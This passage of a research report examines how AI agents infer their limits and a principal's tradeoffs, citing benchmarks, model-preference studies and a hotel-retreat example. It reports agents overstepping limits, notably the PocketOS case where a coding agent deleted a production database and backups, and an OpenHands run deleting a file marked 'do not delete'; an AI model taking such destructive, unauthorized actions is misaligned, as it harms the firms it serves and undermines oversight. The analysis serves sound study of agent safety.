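Qu and colleagues used a benchmark generator called OverEager-Gen to measure the effect of stating a limit explicitly. They wrote 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether a paragraph stated what the user had consented to. They also turned off the agent's confirmation prompts. When Claude Code ran GLM-4.6, an older model from Z.ai, it overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. When it ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3.9% and 15.8%.

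Qu and colleagues conclude that a test can make an agent look more discerning than it is if it includes a description of the agent's boundary, because the agent then doesn't need to infer it. The same result is encouraging for someone drafting a mandate, because a single paragraph prevented most of the overstepping.

The effect was much weaker in a larger set of 500 scenarios, which varied several other features at once. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios when the limit was not stated, 12.2% when an accompanying file hinted at it, and 11.8% when it was stated explicitly. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues describe the original 76 scenarios as a hand-picked set that is especially sensitive to the wording, so 17.1 percentage points is closer to the largest effect a written limit might have than to its usual effect.

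The 11.8% is the more worrying figure, because in those scenarios the agent had been given the limit in writing. In one such run, the OpenHands agent, using GLM-4.6, deleted a file marked "do not delete" and another that the user needed for compliance. The agent either disobeyed the instruction or overlooked it, so being better at inferring unstated permissions wouldn't have prevented the error. The true figure may be somewhat lower than 11.8%, since the automatic scoring was strict. In a sample of 50 runs that people also reviewed, it flagged 25, and the reviewers agreed with 19 of those.

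Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench from 69 operations that software teams routinely carry out, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service. They worded each operation in 32 ways, from fully explicit to very vague, and compared the system's state before and after each run. Across five combinations of model and harness, agents crossed a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted.

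How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. When the instruction named the exact object, agents that acted changed the wrong thing in 9.6% of runs, compared with 75.1% for the vaguest references. A vague description of the action did less damage, because agents could often work out what was meant when they knew which object it concerned. For the retreat, "accept the Grange Hotel's quote of 3 March" is therefore safer than "accept the good quote".

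Even when the instruction named the exact object, agents went beyond the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, for example by using a broader command than the job required.

### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026, which Ji and colleagues cite, shows how unstated and written limits can combine. PocketOS supplies software to car rental firms. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups.

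The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later said it had recovered the data.

The rule that the agent quoted after deleting the volume prohibited only "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user had not explicitly requested. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface, which is unrelated to git. Many accounts, including Chandler's, describe the agent as ignoring a broader instruction not to run destructive commands.

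| Limit | Was it in writing? | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Don't run destructive git commands unless the user asks | Yes | Ran a destructive command of another kind |
| Don't delete storage at the hosting provider | Not in the rule it quoted, but the purpose of that rule implies it | Deleted a volume |
| Keep the work within the staging environment | The task implied it | Assumed that the deletion would affect only staging |
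| Find out what a command will delete before running it | No, but it is a shared norm | Didn't read Railway's documentation |

The written rule mentioned only git, so it didn't literally cover erasing a storage volume, but a competent engineer would hardly take that as permission. The agent's main failures were therefore not extending the rule to an obviously similar case and not checking a fact. Its explanation that it had "guessed" is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model asked to explain a mistake can give a plausible account that doesn't match the actual cause.

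Even if the volume really had contained only test data, deleting it would have been outside the agent's authorization by the standard of Zhang and colleagues, because nobody had asked for the deletion and fixing a credential didn't obviously include it. PocketOS might never have noticed, and no incident monitor would have recorded it.

The agent also had more access than it needed. Chandler reports that, according to Railway, the agent held a token with full permissions and used an old interface without the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere. Railway has since added the delay. For the retreat, the equivalent precaution is a payment card with a £500 limit, which would apply even if the agent misread the mandate. The card wouldn't stop the agent from signing a contract, so the firm would still need to put that limit in writing.

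### How often agents overstep in ordinary use

These experiments are good evidence that agents often treat an action as permitted because it is available and useful, and that they seldom stop because they haven't been given permission. The results are of little use for estimating how often this happens in everyday use, because the researchers chose tasks in which overstepping was likely or easy to observe.

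| Benchmark | Rate of overstepping | Runs counted | Why ordinary use may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-BENCH, missing constraint | 95.3% | All runs of that version | Agents could not have guessed many of the limits |
| AuthorizationBench | 19.2% | All runs | The tasks come from known failures |
| OverEager-Gen, 500 scenarios | 0.2% to 27.7%, by product and model | All completed runs for some products, all runs for others | The scenarios had to separate cautious from reckless behaviour |
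| UnderSpecBench | 55.8% to 67.8% | Runs in which the agent acted | Most instructions were vague and nobody confirmed actions |

Changing only the denominator can make the same results look different. As a share of all runs, the UnderSpecBench figures are between 27.0% and 46.3%, because in many runs the agent asked a question or stopped without acting.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to OverEager-Gen, shows how much the measured rate of overstepping depends on the selection of scenarios. It found overstepping in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. This is close to the 19.2% in AuthorizationBench only by coincidence, because SNARE directed more of its runs towards the scenarios that most often caused overstepping and added small nudges to the prompts and files, and its average depends on those choices.

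The products also ranked differently in the two studies. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the earlier study, at most 4.5% with any model, but in SNARE it had the highest rate, 57.2%, when it ran GLM-5. The studies used different scenarios and partly different models, so neither ranking is enough reason for a firm to buy one product over another.

The tests could understate how often agents overstep. AuthorizationBench counts only the unauthorized actions that its designers listed in advance, and its runs last about five minutes. An agent with M4 would work for a year and have many more occasions to overstep. Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of their tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and harness. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three, so a single trial without a violation is weak evidence that an agent will respect the limits.

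Chandler mentions 698 real incidents of covert, deceptive or unrequested actions by AI systems, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience identified between October 2025 and March 2026. Nobody can calculate the missing rate from this count without knowing how many tasks people delegated in those months. The count also leaves out any overstepping that users never noticed or reported.

A firm could measure how often its own agent takes unauthorized actions. During the first month of M4, it could log all the agent's messages, bookings and payments, and have the manager mark a random sample as authorized or not. The sample should include actions that turned out well, and the manager should judge each action by what the agent had permission to do at the time.

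## Finding a principal's exchange rates between goals

An agent with M3 has narrowed the venues to two hotels that differ only in price and distance. Hotel A costs £2,400 less than hotel B but adds 80 hours of staff travel, so the choice depends on whether an hour of an employee's time is worth more than £30 to the firm. The agent could still not know which contract to sign, even if it knew every relevant norm and had written permission to sign either one.

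### Five goals, ten pairs and four rates

M3 has at least five goals: low cost, little travel, a good programme, high attendance and low emissions. Any two can conflict, which makes ten pairs, but the agent needs only four exchange rates, a price in pounds for each goal other than low cost. The other six rates follow by division. For example, if the firm would pay £40 to save an hour of travel and £160 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide, then avoiding a tonne must be worth four hours of travel.

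Decision analysts express this with an additive value function. The classic textbook treatment is by Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Decisions with multiple objectives preferences and value tradeoffs*. For a hotel *a* and five goals, the function is:

v(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + w₃v₃(a) + w₄v₄(a) + w₅v₅(a)

Each v on the right is the hotel's score on one goal, say from 0 for the worst hotel on the list to 1 for the best. Each w is that goal's weight. The weights add up to 1, so any four of them determine the fifth.

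A weight means little without the range it covers. Suppose the hotels' costs span £6,000 and their travel times span 150 hours. At £40 an hour, the travel range is also worth £6,000, so cost and travel get equal weights. If the most expensive hotels then sell out and costs span only £3,000, travel should get twice the weight of cost, although the firm's priorities haven't changed. "An hour of travel is worth £40" is therefore a better line for a mandate than "cost and travel matter equally", because it stays correct when the list of hotels changes.

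### When goals do not simply add up

The additive function assumes that the exchange rate between any two goals doesn't depend on the other goals, and that extra points on one goal are worth the same at any level of another. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a house buyer whose preferences violate the second assumption. He would use extra space for parties if the house were cheap, but an expensive house would leave him no money to entertain, so the space would only mean more cleaning.

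Programme quality and attendance have the same problem. If a better speaker is worth £20 to each person who hears her, she is worth £800 to an audience of 40 and £200 to an audience of ten, so the two goals multiply. Health economists also multiply length and quality of life in the quality-adjusted life year because, as Morton points out, extending a life by no time has no value, however healthy the patient would have been.

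Interactions like this add to the numbers the agent needs.

| Assumption about the five goals | Independent numbers |
|---|---|
| Each goal adds its value separately | 4 |
| One pair interacts | 5 |
| Every pair may interact | 14 |
| Every combination of goals may interact | 30 |

The last row counts five single goals, ten pairs, ten groups of three, five groups of four and one group of five. That makes 31 numbers, but only their relative sizes matter, so the agent needs 30. All four rows assume that the agent knows how the score on each goal rises from worst to best. If the third hour of travel is worse than the first, the agent needs extra numbers to describe the curve.

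Few principals would answer 30 questions, and few would need to. Bacchus and Grove (2013) show that one can draw the goals as a network in which only linked goals have to be valued together. Redefining the goals may be even simpler. Morton can't value coffee without knowing whether he will also get milk, and suggests merging the two into one option. The firm could likewise replace programme quality and attendance with a single goal, the number of people who have a useful day.

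### Asking for the rates

Morton calls it "a hopeless undertaking" to ask for scores and weights before everyone understands the problem, so the agent should first agree the goals and the options with the manager. It can then look for her point of indifference, where she can't choose between two hotels that differ only in price and one other goal. For travel, the questions might go as follows:

- Hotel B costs £2,400 more than A and saves 80 hours. She picks B, so an hour is worth at least £30 to her.
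- B costs £4,800 more. She picks A, so an hour is worth at most £60.
- B costs £3,600 more. She picks A again, which lowers the ceiling to £45.
- B costs £3,200 more. She can't decide, so her rate is about £40.

Similar questions would show how much the principal would pay to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions, invite an extra guest or improve the programme. The principal would first need a way to compare programmes, such as a day with an outside trainer against a day without one.

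The agent can then check the answers against each other. If an hour is worth £40 and a tonne £160, the manager should be indifferent between flying the staff to the hotel and sending them by a coach that adds 20 hours of travel and avoids five tonnes, because each difference is worth £800. If she firmly prefers the flights, at least one of her answers is wrong. The agent should show her the conflict and let her choose which answer to change, since averaging them would produce a rate she never agreed to.

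Her rate may also depend on the size of the saving. At £40 an hour she would pay £160 to save four hours, but that is only three minutes per person in each direction, and she may not want to pay anything for it. A saving of 320 hours is four hours per person in each direction, or a whole working day per round trip, and she might pay far more than the £12,800 that the rate implies. It also matters how the travel time is shared, since eighty hours could mean an extra hour each way for everyone or an extra four hours each way for ten people from the Aberdeen office. So the agent should ask about both small and large differences, and say whose travel time they would affect.

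The staff spend the hours travelling and the firm pays the bill, so the manager is an imperfect judge of what an hour is worth. Morton notes that different people can supply different parts of the analysis. The manager could ask the staff how much they mind the journey and still set the price of an hour herself.

### Preferences that people build while answering

A sceptic could say that the agent's questions created the £40 figure. The manager had never put a price on an hour in a coach, and if the first question had been about £8,000 instead of £2,400, she might have ended up at £70. Morton accepts much of this. He writes that the criteria for a decision needn't "really 'exist' in the world", and cites research showing that people are often unsure of their own objectives even in matters important to them.

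He treats this as a reason for a more careful process. The firm has to pick a hotel, and its choice will imply some price for an hour whether or not anyone states it. A price that the manager has thought about and compared with her other answers is better than one that nobody noticed. His reply is convincing as long as her answer stays much the same when the questions change. If it moves from £40 to £70 when the starting point changes, the agent has found a range and should record it as one.

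The sceptic's point is a more serious problem for inferring the rate. If the manager forms her preference by answering, even a very capable agent would have had no preference to discover beforehand. It could predict what she would say at the end of an interview, but the prediction would depend on which interview it assumed.

### How much people differ

An agent needs to know its own principal's exchange rates because people's rates differ. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports on the Global Preference Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries that hold about 90% of the world's population. The survey measured patience, altruism, trust, attitudes to risk, and the tendency to return favours and to punish unfairness. These preferences differed substantially between countries, and even more between people within the same country.

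Several of these attitudes amount to exchange rates between goals. Risk tolerance affects how much a firm would pay for a refundable booking, patience affects whether it would pay in March for a discount in June, and altruism affects how hard it would bargain with a small family hotel. The survey didn't ask about coach journeys, and a firm's policy depends on more than its manager's temperament. Still, the finding suggests that a principal's country is a weaker guide to their tradeoffs than to their manners. Falk and colleagues also found that preferences vary with age, gender and cognitive ability, so an agent might do better with a fuller description of the person.

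### Right about the average, wrong about the person

If half of all firms valued an hour of travel at £10 and the other half at £60, a model that estimated £35 for every firm would be exactly right about the average but wrong by £25 for each firm. Given the choice between hotels A and B, it would choose B every time, and half the firms would pay £2,400 for something they didn't want.

This problem shows up in research on digital twins, which are language models given a lot of information about one person and asked to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, including some from economic games and a pricing study. The participants and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to apply for a job.

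Peng and colleagues scored accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale's range. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the twins' answers predict which people will answer higher than others.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
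|---|---|---|
| Nothing (answers drawn at random, without a model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

On a seven-point scale, an accuracy of 0.734 means a typical error of 1.6 points, and 0.748 means 1.5. Five hundred answers therefore reduced the error by only about a tenth of a point. They improved the correlation more, but at 0.20 it was still weak. The twins also differed from one another less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Changing the underlying model, including to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, never raised the correlation above 0.232.

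The twins weren't especially good at predicting average answers either. Their average differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and Peng and colleagues estimate that this makes it roughly as accurate as asking ten people.

Earlier studies reported much better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews predicted people's answers to a well-known American social survey 0.83 times as accurately as people reproduced their own answers. Twins built from demographic facts alone scored 0.74. On economic games, the closest thing in that research to a tradeoff over money, the interview-based twins scored only 0.66. Peng and colleagues add that well-known surveys may have been in the models' training data, whereas many of their own questions were new.

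*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a later study, is consistent with this. It compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with those of real people, and concludes that a low average error is no evidence that a model has captured the individual. Many of the models stayed close to what people in general would say, and the clearest exceptions were limited to particular models and traits.

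People can rank the same kind of thing differently from the crowd. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) ranked language models separately for each of 115 active users of a site where people vote on models' answers. Users' rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of 0.04 on one statistical measure and 0.43 on another. The large gap between the two measures suggests that individual rankings are noisy, but even a correlation of 0.43 would make the overall ranking a poor guide to any one user's preferences.

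A twin may do better if it can decline to answer. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a model answered only when it was more than 75% confident and left the other questions to the human. It answered 51% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. That may be good enough for a survey, but the choice between hotels A and B depends on whether an exchange rate is above or below a particular figure.

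### What past choices reveal

A firm's own records should be better evidence than its manager's personality. Suppose the firm paid £1,800 extra last year for a hotel that saved 60 hours, and the year before refused to pay £2,500 extra to save 50. If nothing else differed between the two choices, the firm values an hour at between £30 and £50, so the agent can choose hotel B with some confidence. But something else nearly always differs, e.g. the more expensive hotel may have had a better conference room, or a previous manager may have made the choice.

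Models don't reliably draw such careful conclusions. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between 240 pairs of Hong Kong hotel rooms on a user's behalf, and calculated the value of each feature from those choices. Without information about the user, Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices implied a value of HK$849 a night for access to the hotel's club. When the researchers added three past choices in which the user took the more expensive room, that value rose tenfold to about HK$8,500, although no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200. The value rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama 3.3 70B and 8.5 for GPT-4o.

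The direction of these changes makes sense, since someone who keeps choosing expensive rooms probably cares less about price. But three choices can't show how much less, and the models made far larger changes than that evidence could support.

A short description of the user's situation had an even larger effect. Reusens and colleagues told the models that the user was on a business trip and that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The value Gemini 3.1 Pro placed on club access rose to HK$92,562, so in practice price had almost no effect on its choices. When the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, the same model took the cheaper room every time, however small the saving. A manager who writes "the firm is paying, and we want people to be comfortable" may intend it as general guidance, but an agent could take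 it as an instruction to ignore the bill.

Models can also miss preferences that users have already revealed. *CUPID* (2025) gave models about eight earlier conversations with a user and asked what the user would want from a new request. No model scored above 60% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented preferences, and most scored below 50%. Many of the worst answers relied on common sense or the wording of the request instead of the conversations. Those models are over a year old, and newer ones have probably improved, since models with more training and more time to reason did better.

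Conversation may help an agent learn preferences that a user hasn't stated. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models can generally do this, although success varied a lot between tasks.

### The rates an agent supplies for itself

If nobody states a rate and the agent doesn't ask for one, its choice of hotels will still follow some rate of its own. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured these rates in 28 models by asking each to choose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks. Prices, review scores and other details varied from task to task, so the paper could estimate how much more each model would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review score.

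Five models nearly always chose whichever hotel was listed first. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the value of one review point on a $250 room ranged from $68 to $1,071. Given the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393. For 40 staff in single rooms, that difference would come to $5,840 a night.

More capable models made more consistent choices, but they differed in whether they favoured price or quality. Valuations differed even within one model family. GPT-5.4 valued a review point at $107, the smaller Mini at $222 and the still smaller Nano at $500. A firm that moves its agent to a cheaper model could therefore end up booking more expensive hotels.

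All 20 models valued a review point more highly than people seem to. Kireyev collected studies of human bookings and hotel prices, which estimated the value of a point at between zero and about $61 for a comparable room. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different methods and nobody has given people the same 3,600 tasks. The models' dollar figures also depend on the response format. When models reasoned in writing before answering, Phi-4 Mini's figure fell from $1,020 to $147, although the order of the models stayed broadly the same.

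The monetary value that models place on a person's time has had less study, and the best evidence concerns old models. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models that they were making decisions for a user who could get a refund by waiting longer for an appointment, and found the refund at which each model would accept an hour's wait. The threshold was €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also varied with wording. GPT-4o's threshold was €5.32 when the prompt described the user in the third person and €2.49 when the user wrote in the first person. If these rates carried over to coach journeys, all six models would send the staff to hotel A without mentioning that they had valued the staff's time at less than the British minimum wage.

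| Tradeoff | Source | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for an hour's wait | Cedro and colleagues | €0.20 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | €11.09 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Extra per night for one review point | Kireyev | $68 (Gemma2 9B) | $1,071 (Phi-4 Mini) |
| Extra per night for club access | Reusens and colleagues | HK$849 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | HK$1,874 (Llama 3.3 70B) |

For comparison, Reusens and colleagues cite an earlier study in which human guests valued club access at HK$437.

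Sellers can influence these rates. The prompts in that experiment described the club's breakfast and evening cocktails, and when the researchers cut the description, the value Llama placed on club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A hotel could therefore raise an agent's bid by writing more about its facilities. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price to price-sensitive models, but 14% to GPT-4o mini and more than 80% to two weaker models. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), changes in order, ratings, price and nudges each moved people's choices by 4 to 10 percentage points, and some agents' choices by more than 90.

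### Stable rankings and unstable prices

Some researchers think models' tradeoffs amount to a system of values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of possible outcomes drawn from 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a pet parrot. They used each model's choices to estimate a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. A single set of utilities accounted better for the choices of larger models, and larger models' utilities were more similar to each other.

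Mazeika and colleagues found exchange rates by varying the quantity of each good. They assumed that a good's utility follows a ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity and a and b are constants fitted for that good, so each extra unit counts for less than the one before. The exchange rate between two goods comes from the quantities at which their utilities are equal. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model might well deny this if asked directly, because the rate appears only in the pattern of many choices.

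Mazeika and colleagues' finding that large models grow more alike need not contradict Kireyev's results, because two models can rank 500 outcomes in much the same order and still disagree about how much extra to pay for a better hotel.

It is less clear that the rankings govern what models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the first part of the experiment with seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but the paper still reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) applies a harder test to the same outcomes. It strengthens or weakens one relevant property of each outcome in small steps and checks whether the preference changes with it.

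Ranking is also easier than pricing. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a written description of a person's preferences and applied much the same check the retreat agent would apply to its manager. They asked the models for the most the person would pay for each of two hotel rooms, and how far the price of one room would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. The two answers should agree, but no model's answers fitted a single set of values. For hotels, even the best-fitting values were off by 19% to 45% of the average price, depending on the model. For flights and flats, they were off by 2% to 6%.

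In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two ways of asking pointed clearly to different choices. People are inconsistent too, and Ford and colleagues didn't test whether models are less consistent than people. Still, the result is a reason not to have an agent interview an imaginary manager and treat her answers as data.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar pattern with investments. Twelve models chose between portfolios with different expected returns and risks. The models ranked the portfolios consistently, but the strength of their preferences changed when the researchers moved an option or added a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others.

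Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's risk aversion in one number, β. In their formula, a portfolio's value is its return minus β times a measure of risk (the variance plus the square of the return). All twelve models were risk-averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. With Qwen's β, the safer portfolio is worth 7.1 and the riskier one 8.8. With Ministral's β, the safer portfolio is worth 4.7 and the riskier one 0.1. An investor who says only "invest this sensibly" could therefore get either portfolio, depending on the model.

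A principal can change the default, but someone still has to supply the target β. Buchanan and Foster retrained one small model towards two values of β, and its choices then closely matched those values.

### Advisers who must ask about risk

Investment regulators have long dealt with clients who don't state their exchange rates. *2111. Suitability*, a rule from FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States, requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer. The broker must use reasonable diligence to establish the customer's investment profile, which includes age, tax status, other investments, objectives, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 13-31* says firms "generally must attempt to obtain and analyze" this information, and "attempt" allows for customers who won't answer. FINRA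 notes that the rule no longer applies to recommendations covered by Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule.

A broker could find a customer's age and tax status in a file. Risk tolerance is an exchange rate between expected gain and possible loss, and the rule lists it separately instead of letting brokers infer it from the customer's age. The results with digital twins suggest that this is wise.

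A bad hotel for the retreat would do less harm than a ruined pension, and a customer can reject a broker's recommendation, whereas an agent with M3 may book the hotel before anyone sees the choice. But the firm can still borrow the idea of a profile and write a short one before the agent starts: "Value an hour of anyone's travel at £40, up to two hours each way. Pay up to £160 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide. Don't choose a date that fewer than 30 people can make, whatever it saves."

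## Estimating which kind grows fastest as a mandate widens

That three-line profile may be enough for one retreat. If the firm gives the agent M4, a year of staff events, the manager will have to write more, and she needs to know whether the extra lines should cover norms, permissions or exchange rates. No published study seems to have measured how each kind grows as a mandate widens, but a rough count for the four mandates shows what the answer depends on.

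### A count for the four mandates

These numbers are an illustration, not data. They leave out plain facts, such as the date of the retreat. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| Mandate | Goals | Shared norms | Permissions | Exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, list three venues | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| M2, book one | 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| M3, organise the retreat | 5 | 13 | 16 | 4 |
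| M4, run staff events for the year | 7 | 14 | 24 | 6 |

The norms behind the count are:

- **M1:** report prices truthfully, admit what it couldn't check, be polite, keep staff details private, consider guests with disabilities, take no secret commission
- **M2 adds:** don't invent a rival's quote, read terms before accepting them, release rooms the firm no longer needs, keep promises to the hotel
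- **M3 adds:** give guests fair notice, don't press anyone to join an activity, share unexpected losses fairly
- **M4 adds:** don't always give the same team the inconvenient dates

Each widening of the mandate adds fewer new norms than the last because different pieces of work draw on the same stock of norms. An agent that is polite to hotels needs no further norm to be polite to caterers. Suppose the stock holds 15 norms, and each piece of work has an independent 0.4 probability of requiring each norm. After *t* pieces of work, the agent will have needed 15 × (1 − 0.6ᵗ) norms on average, which is 6.0 after one piece, 9.6 after two, 11.8 after three and 13.1 after four.

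The number of permissions grows roughly as the number of resources times the number of kinds of action. In M1 the agent can only look at two resources. In M2 it can also tell outsiders about them and commit them, which makes six permissions. M3 has four resources and four kinds of action, and M4 has six resources and the same four kinds of action. Each entry below gives the narrowest mandate in which the permission comes up. An asterisk marks an action that a competent stranger would have reason to ask about first.

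| Resource | Look at | Tell outsiders | Commit | Change or cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | See last year's spending (M1) | Tell a hotel the firm's top price (M2) | Pay a deposit* (M2) | Give up a refund* (M3) |
| Venue contracts | Read earlier contracts (M1) | Show one hotel another's quote* (M2) | Sign a contract* (M2) | Cancel a signed contract* (M3) |
| Staff time | Read calendars* (M3) | Tell a trainer who is coming (M3) | Block out two days (M3) | Move meetings that clash* (M3) |
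| Staff details | Read reply forms (M3) | Send dietary needs to the hotel (M3) | Enter staff for an activity* (M3) | Delete the details afterwards* (M3) |
| Supplier accounts | See past orders (M4) | Pass on the firm's negotiated rates (M4) | Open a credit account* (M4) | Close an account* (M4) |
| Freelancers | See what the firm paid them before (M4) | Brief one on the firm's plans* (M4) | Hire one* (M4) | End a job early* (M4) |

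M1's two goals are low cost and little travel. M2 adds a good programme, because the rooms the agent books limit what the day can include. M3 adds high attendance and low emissions, and M4 adds contact between teams and little lost working time. Each extra goal adds one exchange rate if the goals don't interact.

If goals do interact, or if rates differ between kinds of event, the numbers rise faster. With *n* goals, they are:

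| How the rates behave | Formula | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each goal adds its value separately | n − 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The same, but with separate rates for each of four kinds of event in M4 | (n − 1) × kinds of event | 1 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Every pair of goals may interact | n(n + 1)/2 − 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Every combination may interact | 2ⁿ − 2 | 2 | 6 | 30 | 126 |

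On the simplest assumptions, permissions grow fastest, from 2 to 24. Exchange rates match permissions if the firm would pay different amounts to save an hour of travel to a two-day retreat, a quiz night, a training day and a summer party. They exceed permissions if every pair of goals interacts, but few firms' preferences are likely to be that complex.

The totals also depend on how finely one divides the items. Somebody who split politeness into greeting people, thanking them and replying promptly would count more norms. The growth between rows depends less on this if the same person divides all the rows in the same way.

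### Items still open after good inference

A good agent can fill in many of these items without instruction. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) notes that a missing requirement may be in the records of previous orders, or that only the manager may be able to supply it. Removing the items that a competent stranger could settle shortens the table.

| Mandate | Norms still open | Permissions still open | Exchange rates still open |
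|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| M3 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| M4 | 1 | 14 | 6 |

The open norm is how to share an unexpected loss, since people may judge an AI agent's proposals more strictly than a person's. The open permissions are marked with asterisks. All the exchange rates stay open because a stranger could rule out only the extremes, though the agent might be able to narrow one or two at a firm with good records. The number of permissions still grows the most, but the agent has settled 10 of the 24 in M4 and none of the six exchange rates.

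Some experimental evidence suggests that models can fill in missing shared knowledge more easily than one principal's particular requirements. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for long tasks that leading models could already do. They sorted the missing information into goals, constraints, inputs (such as which file to use) and context (jargon, business knowledge and implicit requirements). Five models attempted 100 altered versions of tool-use tasks. A version counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

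| Missing information | Solved without asking, lowest to highest model | Change when the model could ask a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 34.6% to 48.1% | +23.1 to +32.7 points |
| Constraint | 30.6% to 36.7% | +28.6 to +44.9 points |
| Input | 34.7% to 49.0% | +26.5 to +42.9 points |
| Context | 75.0% to 91.7% | −8.3 to +16.7 points |

Models could usually work out missing context but not a missing constraint. Context is the category closest to shared norms. Constraints include budgets, time limits and thresholds, which resemble permissions and exchange rates. The match is loose, because context also includes private facts, such as which team should receive a report. Only about a dozen of the 100 versions lacked context, judging by the percentages. Pu and colleagues also chose half of the versions because agents had always failed at them without the missing information, so the success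 rates don't apply to ordinary work.

### Expected loss from getting items wrong

A manager with little time should care more about the harm from mistakes than about the number of open items. The expected loss from each item is the chance that the agent gets it wrong times the harm the mistake would do.

Suppose the agent pays the £2,000 deposit without asking, and there is a one-in-five chance that the firm would have refused and now loses the money. The expected loss is £400.

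Now suppose the agent assumes that the firm would pay £35 to save an hour of travel, but there is an even chance that the true figure is £25. The agent chooses hotel B, which costs £2,400 more than A and saves 80 hours. At £25 an hour, those hours are worth only £2,000 to the firm, so it loses £400. Because the chance of this is one half, the expected loss is £200.

For a norm, there might be a 1% chance that the agent forgets to check for step-free access and the firm has to rebook at a cost of £8,000. The expected loss is then £80, not counting the distress to the colleague who couldn't get in.

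Widening the mandate changes these figures in different ways. If M4 includes six similar events, the mistaken exchange rate affects all of them, and its expected loss rises to £1,200. The manager may never notice this mistake, because no invoice would show it. She probably would notice a lost deposit and set a limit afterwards, which keeps that loss near £400. Exchange rates would then be the most expensive kind to get wrong, although M4 has fewer than half as many open rates as open permissions. But if one of the events is a party with a £20,000 deposit, the same one-in-five chance of losing it gives an expected loss of £4,000, and permissions again become the most expensive kind.

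Expected loss therefore depends mostly on the largest commitment the agent can make and on how often a mistake can repeat before somebody sees it, so there is no general ranking of the kinds by expected loss.

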